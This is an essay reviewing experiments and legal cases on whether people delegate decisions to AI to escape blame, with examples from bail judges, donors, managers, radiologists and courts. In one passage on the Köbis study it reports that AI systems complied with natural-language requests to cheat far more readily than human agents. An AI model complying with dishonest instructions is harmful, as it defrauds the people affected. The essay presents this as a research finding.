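Judges can also quote a score in court without letting it change their decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports how 27 judges in four large US courts described their use of risk scores. At the start of most hearings Esthappan observed, the judge said the day's decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". Judges cited a score when it suited them politically, and otherwise said "despite the risk score" and gave some other reason.

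A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall said that judges sometimes use the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", such as releasing a defendant whom the victim wants in jail. It isn't clear whether the score only made such releases easier to announce or led Hall to release defendants he wouldn't otherwise have dared to, as Albright's theory predicts.

Judges seem to take little political risk when they override a score to be harsher. Esthappan watched one judge interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low risk score. The judge ordered the man detained because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She may well have been right, since the score did not account for weapons. But judges told Esthappan that they feared seeing a bad release in the newspaper, and needless detention drew no similar scrutiny. This would explain why so many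 Kentucky judges still required money bail against the state's advice.

Esthappan concludes that scores mainly help judges justify punitive decisions, though Hall's example is a lenient decision. The interviews show that judges value scores as protection from criticism, which Albright's court records could not show. But the interviews rely on what judges chose to say about themselves, and they don't measure how often a score changed a decision.

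### Who chooses the cut-off

A risk score ranks defendants, but somebody has to choose the cut-off for recommending release. In Kentucky, the state recommended release without money bail for scores below 14. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. With a cut-off of 2, the recommendations would have been stricter than the judges' existing practice. The predictions would have been equally accurate with all three cut-offs, so a study of the score's accuracy could not have shown which policy the state had adopted.

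Albright reports David Hausman's finding that the release rate at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people for deportation, fell by 50% after the agency's risk assessment tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall, if any, was due to the loss of the recommendations. Officers may also have taken the change as a sign of what their superiors wanted. But they could also no longer defend a release that went badly by pointing to the tool's recommendation.

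Protection from blame can lead to better decisions when fear of blame was making them worse. Suppose that, on the scale used earlier, misconduct by a released defendant is a loss of 5 for the public but 10 for the judge, because of the headlines, while detention is a loss of 1 for both. The public would want a release threshold of 10%, but the judge's is 5%. Many of the judge's detentions are then defensive, and a recommendation that halves the blame for a bad release removes the reason for them. If it removed three-quarters of the blame, however, the threshold would rise to 20% and the judge would release people whom the public would rather detain.

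Kentucky's lawmakers wanted fewer people held in jail for being unable to afford bail, and the recommendation moved judges in that direction. Albright's results cover bail decisions but not what defendants did after release, so they don't show whether the change was good on balance. They do show that an official recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the decision-maker no new information about the case. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants also has to choose a cut-off, and may leave that to whoever sets up the software, whereas Kentucky's was in a public statute that voters could object to.

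## Whether people hand decisions to AI to shed responsibility

Court records can show that a recommendation changed what judges did, but not whether the judges wanted something else to take the blame. In an experiment, researchers can let people make a decision or pass it to someone or something else, and vary whether anyone can punish them afterwards. People might delegate a decision to AI because they fear punishment or because they would feel guilty about making it themselves. Superiors can reduce the fear by changing whom they punish, but they have much less control over guilt.

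### Passing an unfair decision to a person

The standard experiment on shedding blame used human delegates. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. One of them, the decision-maker, chose between a fair and an unfair way to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave 9 each to the decision-maker and a second player, and 1 each to two receivers. The decision-maker could also leave the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. In some sessions, one of the receivers could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

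Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from decision-makers who chose the unfair split themselves, but only 1.31 from those who delegated to a second player who then chose it. They took 3.96 from the second player. The share of blame that delegators kept, λ, was therefore about 0.3. Decision-makers seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when a receiver could punish them and only 17% when nobody could. Under the threat of punishment, delegators also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points against 4.80 for those who chose fairly and 4.73 for those who chose unfairly. When other groups played ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish delegation more harshly, and decision-makers delegated more often in the later rounds.

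The money at stake and the available delegate were the same with and without punishment, so the rise from 17% to 56% is good evidence that people delegate to avoid punishment. Each condition had only about 35 decision-makers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 17% who delegated without punishment gave up control of the outcome with no money to gain, so some of them may have wanted to feel less responsible.

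In another version, the decision-maker could delegate only to a computerized die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time. Receivers took 2.98 points from the decision-maker after an unfair roll, compared with 4.64 after a direct unfair choice, which makes λ about 0.64. Delegating to a die protects the decision-maker less than delegating to another person does, presumably because a die cannot deserve blame. As with the die, nobody can take points from an AI system, but the system seems to choose, as the second player does.

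A delegate may not need much real power to deflect blame. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that receivers punished decision-makers less for acting through an intermediary, even if the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. But what people delegate seems to matter. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, decision-makers kept the decision and had a spokesperson announce it, and receivers punished both of them more often and more heavily for unfair allocations. A manager who decides alone and has a chatbot deliver the bad news may therefore be blamed no less.

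### A real donation

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether people would rather pass a moral decision to an AI or to a person. Participants chose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. If they did nothing for 20 seconds, the money went to the net. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant, but if they did, they would never learn which charity got the money.

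In the first study, of 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, of more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, sampled to match each population by age and gender, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. A follow-up with 592 Americans makes it unlikely that participants avoided the human delegate to spare a stranger a hard choice. Telling participants that the other person had already decided and need do nothing more hardly changed delegation to people (11.6%, compared with 11% without the explanation), while 18.6% delegated to the AI.

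Indifference does not explain the delegation well either. In the first study, 24% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 10% of those who found it very easy. Having some participants decide which of two donations to destroy, instead of which to make, did not significantly change how many delegated.

To test whether people were shedding responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the choice hypothetical for some participants in their second study. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. They had expected the rise but not the fall. They suggest that it is hard to justify leaving a moral choice to a stranger, who has no better claim to make it, whereas an AI looks like a different way of deciding. People who delegated said they felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated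 to the AI. This could mean that delegating made them feel less responsible, or that people who want little responsibility delegate more.

By participants' own account, however, the AI attracted people who thought it would choose well, but hardly anyone extra who wanted to shed responsibility. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Because many more people delegated to the AI, the number who wanted to hand over responsibility was almost the same for both, at 13 for the AI and 12 for a person, out of about 400 participants who had each option. Thirty people delegated to the AI because they expected a better decision, compared with one who delegated to a person for that reason.

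People may evade responsibility without admitting it or noticing it. But nobody could punish these participants, and no superior would ask them to explain themselves, so delegating gave them no added protection from blame.

### Convenient beliefs about competence

The participants had little reason to think the AI would choose better than they would. Hüholt and Szech told them nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated people like them.

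Hüholt and Szech suspect that participants convinced themselves the AI was competent because this gave them a respectable reason to delegate. Their evidence is participants' ratings of AI's competence at such decisions on a five-point scale. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated it 2.81 on average when the consequences were real and 2.63 when they were hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it 2.47 in both cases. Real consequences don't make an AI more competent, so the participants' own situation must have affected their ratings.

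The difference is small, and self-deception is not the only explanation. Participants rated the AI after they had decided, so those who delegated to it may have been defending their choice. Real consequences may also make people think harder about who would choose well. People who honestly think an AI would choose better than a random stranger would then delegate more to the AI and less to the stranger, as happened here. The ratings are also slight evidence against self-deception, because they rose most for the general statement that AI can make good moral decisions and least for the statement that AI would choose better than the participant between these two donations, which would have been the best excuse for delegating.

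If people do adjust their beliefs in this way, surveys will miss many of the decisions they make to protect themselves. Suppose a manager is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 70% of the time. A manager who knows this and follows the AI to avoid blame is deciding defensively, but one who has come to believe that the AI is right 85% of the time could honestly report choosing the better option. Either way, the organization suffers ten extra errors per 100 decisions. Artinger and colleagues' German survey would have missed the second manager because it counted only decisions that people recognized as defensive.

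### Algorithm aversion

Most earlier research found people reluctant to rely on algorithms, even ones that performed better than a person. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Hüholt and Szech review studies in which it is especially strong for moral decisions. In one, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray traced this objection to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel.

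Algorithm aversion could keep people from delegating to AI to avoid blame. In the earlier calculation, a manager who is right 80% of the time and can halve the blame by following an AI will follow any AI they believe is right more than 60% of the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time but the manager thinks it is right only 55% of the time, the manager keeps the decision, which is better for the organization. But the same 55% estimate would make the manager turn down an AI that is right 90% of the time.

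Much of the apparent conflict between the donation result and this research comes from the questions researchers asked. Many of the earlier studies asked people to judge a machine as observers or in imaginary cases. People can approve of something for others but refuse it for themselves. For example, they favour self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather not ride in one. With hard moral choices, people may do the reverse and disapprove when others delegate to AI but delegate their own choices, because the person who has to choose is the one who gains from delegating.

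The donors also preferred AI only in comparison with a stranger who had no known expertise. Even with real consequences, about 70% of those who could delegate to the AI decided for themselves, and its average competence rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Managers can usually turn to a colleague, a lawyer or a consultant, and they may prefer an expert to an AI.

### Managers with an adviser to blame

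*Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023) is the closest test of whether managers use AI for protection from superiors. The managers in its experiment preferred a human expert to an AI. The 143 participants, all from German-speaking countries, forecast a company's sales of walking aids. Each received a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI and could change it. The advice was deliberately poor, produced by a method that lags behind when sales are growing.

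Managers earned slightly more for accurate forecasts. If a forecast missed by more than 10%, the fictional board would question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers were exempt from justifying a forecast, however wrong it was, if they had left the adviser's figure unchanged. The paper argues that in real companies, managers get this protection from a well-regarded adviser but not from a poorly regarded one. The experiment varied the exemption itself, not the adviser's reputation.

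| Adviser | Average change to the advice, no exemption | Average change, with exemption | Average forecast error, no exemption | Average error, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% | 16.98% | 18.40% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% | 16.96% | 16.97% |

When the adviser was a human expert, the exemption roughly halved the changes managers made to the forecast and raised their forecast error by 1.4 percentage points. When the adviser was an AI, it made little difference. Ordinary algorithm aversion doesn't explain this, because managers did not think the AI less competent or trust it less, and without the exemption they changed both advisers' forecasts by about the same amount. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since the AI's forecast gave them the same way to avoid writing. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers expected superiors to accept a human scapegoat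 more readily than an AI.

This finding would be important if it held up, but the samples are small. Only 23 managers had the exemption with a human expert and 33 with an AI, and the difference between the two advisers just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The evidence that the exemption made forecasts less accurate is weaker still. The average change to the forecast is also an indirect measure. Managers had to leave the forecast exactly as it was to earn the exemption, so the share who did so would be a better measure. Managers with the exemption also felt less responsible whether the adviser was a human or an AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they thought an AI could not take the blame.

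Among managers with the exemption, those who felt comfortable interacting with AI changed its forecast by 4.5% on average, and the rest changed it by 6.9%. Aschauer and colleagues treat this comfort as a sign that the managers saw the AI as socially competent, meaning able to listen, express itself and cope with criticism. An adviser with these skills could help persuade the board that the mistake was not the manager's. But the difference is also only marginally significant (p = 0.071), and the researchers measured the managers' attitudes without varying the AI's abilities. Managers who are comfortable with AI may simply be more willing to use it.

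### Whether conversational AI makes a better scapegoat

The managers in that experiment read a description of a specialized forecasting system but did not talk to it. A current chatbot can explain a forecast and answer objections to it. If advisers are useful as scapegoats because they are socially competent, managers should be more willing to use AI as a scapegoat now than they were then.

Chatbots could also reduce the need for a scapegoat by writing, in a few seconds, the 200-character justification that managers in the experiment were trying to avoid. This would help managers who override the AI as much as those who follow it, so it might make overrides less burdensome. A bad forecast would still threaten a manager's reputation, however well the chatbot explained it.

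Later experiments have used chatbots, but mainly to study selfish or dishonest choices. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, although it took much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure, to isolate the effect of the responsibility people attribute to an AI.

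Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those who generally care more about others were more likely to do so. This suggests that it appealed to people who would otherwise have felt worse about keeping the money, rather than simply attracting selfish people. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it.

AI can also make it easier to cheat without explicitly asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were when they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Most people stayed honest if they had to give the machine explicit rules, so the vagueness of the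 instruction mattered more than the use of a machine. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently ask AI to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but the AI systems were much more likely to comply.

A manager could use the same vagueness by asking an AI to find "the most efficient" staffing plan instead of naming the people to dismiss. That might make the manager feel better, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade the people who lose their jobs that the manager isn't to blame.

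### When people expect to justify themselves

If AI offers protection from superiors, people who expect to have to justify a decision should be more willing to delegate it. In *The Buck Stops There*, Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014) asked 94 graduate business students whether they would let a software agent called TARA arrange their travel to job interviews. The scenarios they read varied in how closely the university and the employers would monitor the arrangements. Students who felt more accountable were more willing to delegate. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because research on human delegates suggested that accountable people keep control.

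Stout and colleagues suggest that the students saw the software as a scapegoat, but they did not test this. Students who expected close scrutiny may instead have wanted an accurate record, since TARA would also record the expenses in an account linked to the university and the employers. They also preferred a version of TARA that asked for their approval before booking, which seems inconsistent with wanting to escape responsibility. Trust in the software predicted their answers much better than accountability did. The students were also only stating what they intended to do with an imaginary product, and the study predates modern AI.

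An accounting experiment points the other way. In *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy on Managers’ Ability*, 146 online participants with management experience played a division manager who hoped for promotion but was about to miss a profit target. They could raise reported profits by lowering three estimates of future costs, such as bad debts. An assistant, either a senior accountant called Bob or a computer program called B.O.B., would then look for information to support the estimates. An auditor might reject the estimates and report whoever was responsible to the company's management.

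On average, participants lowered the estimates by a total of about $69,000 when the human Bob would support them and about $33,000 when the program would. The paper argues that people find it easier to shift responsibility to a human assistant, whose behaviour they feel less able to control. If so, replacing human subordinates with software would make managers behave better by taking away an excuse.

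But the difference between the human and the program is only marginally significant (p = 0.088), and the explanation does not fit all of the data. Participants felt most in control of a program that followed instructions predictably and least in control of one that sometimes departed from them, so they did not feel more in control of software in general. An AI agent that plans its own work might therefore be easier to blame than a program that follows instructions, though in this experiment the less predictable program did not clearly lead to more aggressive estimates than its human equivalent. Participants also made the decision themselves and delegated only the search for supporting evidence.

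### Putting AI on the organization chart

Some companies now describe AI agents as employees instead of tools. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, of whom 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. Employees, unlike tools, have responsibilities, so calling an AI agent an employee might change whom managers blame for a mistake.

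To test this, the researchers gave managers the same five documents, all containing errors, and 20 minutes to check them. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee called Alex had. Across the 813 managers in the analysis, calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on any main outcome.

How the AI was presented did seem to matter to managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their charts. When these managers thought that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents, they scored about 16% lower at finding errors than when they thought the AI was a tool. The share of responsibility they assigned to themselves fell by about 9 percentage points, from 51%, and the share they gave the AI system rose by about 8 points. Their requests for a further review rose by 22 points, from 50%. The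 human employee's name did not have the same effects, so the managers were not just relaxing because a subordinate had done the work.

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, called this behaviour "passing the buck" in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). The article doesn't mention that there was no effect in the sample as a whole. If the survey's 23% also held in the experiment, the affected group had only about 190 members, or about 60 per label. Wiles and colleagues checked that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern, but companies that put AI on their charts may differ in other ways.

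The requests for review are also ambiguous evidence of blame-shifting, because managers who had checked the documents badly had a financial reason to ask. Managers gained money by requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money if they had caught most of them. The shift in responsibility is better evidence, but it shows only whom managers held accountable, and their superiors might differ. It also concerns managers who were already working with AI rather than the decision to start using it.

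### Guilt or fear of superiors

In most of these experiments, participants did not have to answer to anyone for their decisions, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem that people use AI to avoid responsibility.

| Study | Who could hold the participant to account | What it suggests about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Receivers who could take real money | Fear of punishment, with a human delegate |
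| Hüholt and Szech | Nobody | Relief from a hard choice, or honest belief in the AI |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | Nobody | Relief from guilt about keeping money |
| Köbis and colleagues | Nobody | An easier conscience about cheating |
| Aschauer and colleagues | A fictional board that demanded a justification | Protection from superiors, but mainly through human advisers |
| Stout and colleagues | An imagined university and employers | Possibly protection, through software |
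| The earnings experiment | An imagined auditor and superiors | Less protection from software than from a human |
| Wiles and colleagues | Nobody outside the task | Lower felt responsibility for some managers |

There is reasonably good evidence that AI relieves guilt, though sincere confidence in AI could explain part of it. The evidence that people delegate to AI for protection from superiors is much weaker. The three AI experiments with an imagined superior produced no strong results. One found greater willingness to delegate, while the other two suggest that software protects people less than a human does.

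Someone who delegates to ease their conscience has to convince only themselves, and people seem to judge themselves leniently. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian in which people assigned AI more responsibility for their own misdeeds than for other people's. Managers may therefore overestimate how much an AI will shield them from blame. They would then delegate as if λ were 0.5 and learn only after a failure that it was closer to 1.

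The motives also apply to different decisions. Guilt matters when a choice harms somebody, as in dismissals, rationing or the refusal of a benefit. It has little to do with a sales forecast, so a manager who uses AI to avoid blame for a bad forecast must be worried about how other people will judge them.

A better test would copy Bartling and Fischbacher's comparison. Researchers could let managers pass a decision to an AI or to a human expert, and give a real superior the power to cut the pay of only some of the managers. If the managers who face possible pay cuts delegate to the AI more often, they expect delegation to protect them. If they delegate equally often, managers have other reasons for delegating, and changing how an organization punishes failures will not get them to keep the decisions.

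## Whether superiors, courts and the public accept the excuse

A manager who expects to avoid half the blame by following an AI may be wrong, because other people decide how much blame to assign. Their reactions determine λ, the fraction of the usual blame a person still receives after following advice.

When something goes wrong, the person in charge may have followed an AI that was wrong, overridden an AI that was right, or used no AI. λ is the ratio of the blame they receive to the blame they would have received without an AI, so it equals 1 when no AI was used. If λ is above 1 for an override, the person was blamed more for ignoring the AI than they would have been without one.

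### When a machine fails

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people excuse someone whose machine failed. At a German university, 149 students each solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For about half of them the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did. If one randomly chosen answer was right, a third participant received extra money. That person could raise or cut the first student's pay by up to 40 points (€4), and stated in advance how much to add or take away in each situation. The average rewards, in points, were:

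| Available delegate | Own answer right | Delegate's answer right | Own answer wrong | Delegate's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.28 | 20.94 | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Machine | 23.78 | 27.00 | 8.53 | 12.96 |

Even failure earned a small reward on average, so lighter punishment in this experiment meant a larger reward. Students whose machine failed received 4.4 points more than students who failed by themselves (p = 0.041). When a human delegate failed, the difference was only one point and not significant.

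Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. But they compared each kind of delegate only with the student's own work, not with the other kind. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between machine and human delegates, so the machine's advantage could easily be due to chance.

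The protection was also small. If blame is the fall in reward from success to failure, it was 15.25 points for students who used their own answers and 14.04 for those who used the machine, so λ is about 0.92. If both failures are measured against the reward for succeeding without the machine, λ is about 0.71. Both figures are far above the 0.3 in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment with human delegates. In that experiment, however, the delegate had made a selfish choice and the receivers could punish the delegate instead, whereas the failures in the puzzle experiment were honest mistakes and there was nobody else to punish.

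Two of the same researchers, Gogoll and Uhl, found a less favourable reaction to machines in a 2018 experiment. People were strongly averse to giving an algorithm a task that affected somebody else's pay, and observers took a rather critical view of those who did. That task was mathematical, and Feier and colleagues chose visual puzzles for the later study partly because people find it hard to believe that a computer will fail at mathematics. Observers may therefore be more forgiving when the machine's task looks difficult.

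Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, studied how people divide blame when an AI system's decision harms someone. Across three studies with 1,153 participants, people assigned a lot of blame to both the system's developers and its users. Some participants thought it made no sense to blame a machine and didn't, while others blamed it as much as the people. So a superior who agrees that the software was at fault may still hold its user fully responsible.

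A simple explanation from the AI did not change how much participants blamed anyone. If the explanation was openly discriminatory, such as by citing race or gender, they blamed the developers and users more but not the machine. Keeping an AI's written reasons on file may therefore fail to protect a manager, or may provide evidence against them.

### Radiologists who missed what the AI saw

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) compared all three situations in one experiment. They asked 1,334 mock jurors to judge a radiologist whom a patient or the patient's family was suing over a missed diagnosis. One group of 652 read about a brain bleed and another group of 682 about a cancer. Within each group, the case was the same except for what jurors learned about the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the plaintiff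 by answering that the radiologist had not met the duty of care:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, and 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

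Radiologists who missed an abnormality got little protection from an AI that had missed it too. Dividing by the share when no AI was used gives a λ of 0.89 for the bleed and 0.97 for the cancer, and neither is clearly different from 1. When the AI had caught the abnormality, the ratios were 1.29 for the bleed and 1.21 for the cancer. These ratios compare only the chance of losing a case, so they leave out the size of the damages and the harm to the radiologist's reputation.

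Jurors may have had good reason to be harsher in the second situation, because a radiologist who dismissed a specific warning had a better chance to prevent the harm than one who received none. But a warning is weaker evidence if the AI often raises false alarms, and jurors who did not know the error rate could not take this into account. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathize more with the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes.

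Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist in both situations, though less in the cancer case. It makes sense that jurors forgave a radiologist for dismissing an alert when half of the system's alerts are wrong. When the AI also missed the bleed, they may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see, since the AI is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears.

But an AI can have an error rate of only 1% among the scans it clears and still be poor at finding bleeds. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 scans show a bleed. An AI that flags ten of them, along with ten normal scans, clears the other 980, ten of which show bleeds. The disclosed error rates, about 1% for cleared scans and 50% for flagged ones, are then correct, yet the AI misses half of all bleeds. If a radiologist missed one of the same bleeds, their lawyer could still truthfully quote the 1% figure to jurors, who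 might conclude that nobody could have been expected to see it.

### Reading the scan twice

A radiologist who overrides an AI can also reduce the blame by forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. In a 2026 experiment by much of the same team, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

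The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how the radiologist reached the decision. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. This suggests that a second reading removes most of the extra blame for overriding the AI, although the two figures come from different groups of jurors and the 2026 experiment did not include a radiologist without AI.

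Reading twice protects a radiologist who disagrees with the AI, whereas most ways of protecting people who use AI reward them for agreeing with it. It takes more of the radiologist's time, and a hospital that adopts it for legal reasons might let the first reading become a formality. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when both the radiologist and the AI miss the abnormality.

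### What this does to a radiologist's incentives

These reactions give a radiologist a reason to act on an AI's alerts even when they are probably false. Suppose that, without AI, missing a bleed is four times as bad for the radiologist as ordering an unnecessary scan. The radiologist will then order another scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 20%. If an alert makes a miss 1.29 times as bad as it would be without AI, the threshold falls to about 16%. Patients whose chance of a bleed is between 16% and 20% will then get another scan mainly because the radiologist fears how a jury would react to a miss.

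That is a fairly small change, but Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, thinks the pressure is serious. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues of the AI that, for radiologists, "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients experience unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. As with the bail judges, the pressure is mostly in one direction, because an unnecessary scan is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

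The jurors' answers also suggest when a radiologist would be safer without AI. If the AI had flagged a share x of the bleeds the radiologist missed, the average chance of losing a case over a missed bleed is 72.9x + 50(1 − x) percent. This is higher than the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI when x is above about 28%. In the cancer case, the threshold is only 11%. The AI is therefore safest for a radiologist who acts on every alert, which keeps x at zero. One who expects to dismiss alerts often might prefer not to have it, much like the doctors in Dai and Singh's model. These thresholds are imprecise because the small benefit of having an AI that also missed the bleed may be due to chance. They also leave out the main benefit of a good AI, which is that the radiologist misses fewer bleeds.

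### Choosing a treatment against the AI's advice

Doctors can usually defend a treatment decision by showing that they gave standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether this defence still works when an AI recommends something else. They asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

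Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They included German hospital doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. The average ratings were:

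| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although two of the German differences were not statistically significant. In the 2023 American survey, a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was rated about as reasonable as one who gave the unusual dose on its advice, so standard care was no longer clearly the safer choice. This suggests that an AI's recommendation can also weaken managers' defence that they did what everyone in their position does.

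Tobia and colleagues expected the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as more doctors used AI, because people tend to regard common behaviour as reasonable. But the AI's agreement raised American participants' ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 and by only 0.42 in 2023. The two surveys recruited people differently, so the decline may not be real, but the results don't support the prediction.

Neither survey included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether a doctor gains from the AI's agreement or loses from its disagreement. The radiology results suggest that most of the difference comes from disagreement. Both surveys also concern hypothetical lawsuits, and real cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received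 its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review also warns that a doctor might be liable for following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

### The moral crumple zone

In a large organization, the executive who chooses an AI system may not be the person who has to operate it, and the two may not receive the same blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system he or she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

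Suppose an insurance executive buys an AI system that recommends which claims to reject, and requires a claims handler to approve each recommendation. The handler has 200 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. When a newspaper reports that the company wrongly refused to pay for somebody's operation, the executive can truthfully reply that a trained employee reviewed the decision. This leaves the handler exposed to blame, because the handler's name is on the approval and no document records that there was too little time to read the file.

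In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had apparently been watching a television programme, and so deserved some blame. But Uber had made it the driver's job to watch a car drive itself for hours and react within seconds when it failed, which people are bad at.

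Giving operators the power to intervene can increase their share of the blame even if they can't use it in time. In *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024), Arnestad and colleagues found that observers held people more responsible for an AI's mistake if those people could in theory have taken control, even when they had no real chance to do so, as in a sudden car crash.

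Companies may accidentally create crumple zones when they try to make somebody accountable. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* relays researchers' advice to give each AI agent a named human manager. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that this can shift blame onto an employee who approved a system they did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop. Naming a manager is useful if that person can see what the agent does and has the authority and time to stop it, but otherwise it only settles in advance who will be blamed.

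If blame does move downwards, the executive's λ matters more than the average across the organization. An executive whose λ is below 1 may adopt a mediocre AI even if λ is above 1 for the employees who have to use it. The employees' fear of blame won't stop the executive, because they aren't consulted.

### Courts and employers

A company is unlikely to escape liability to a customer by blaming its own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that people travelling to a family funeral could claim a reduced fare after buying their tickets. Air Canada refused to give the discount and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

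The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI는 책임지지 않아요* ("AI doesn't take responsibility"), uses the case to argue that AI increases leaders' responsibilities. That is true of the airline as a company, but the ruling concerned only what it owed its customer. It did not settle which employee should answer for the chatbot, or whether a manager who had bought it from a respected supplier would have been excused. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

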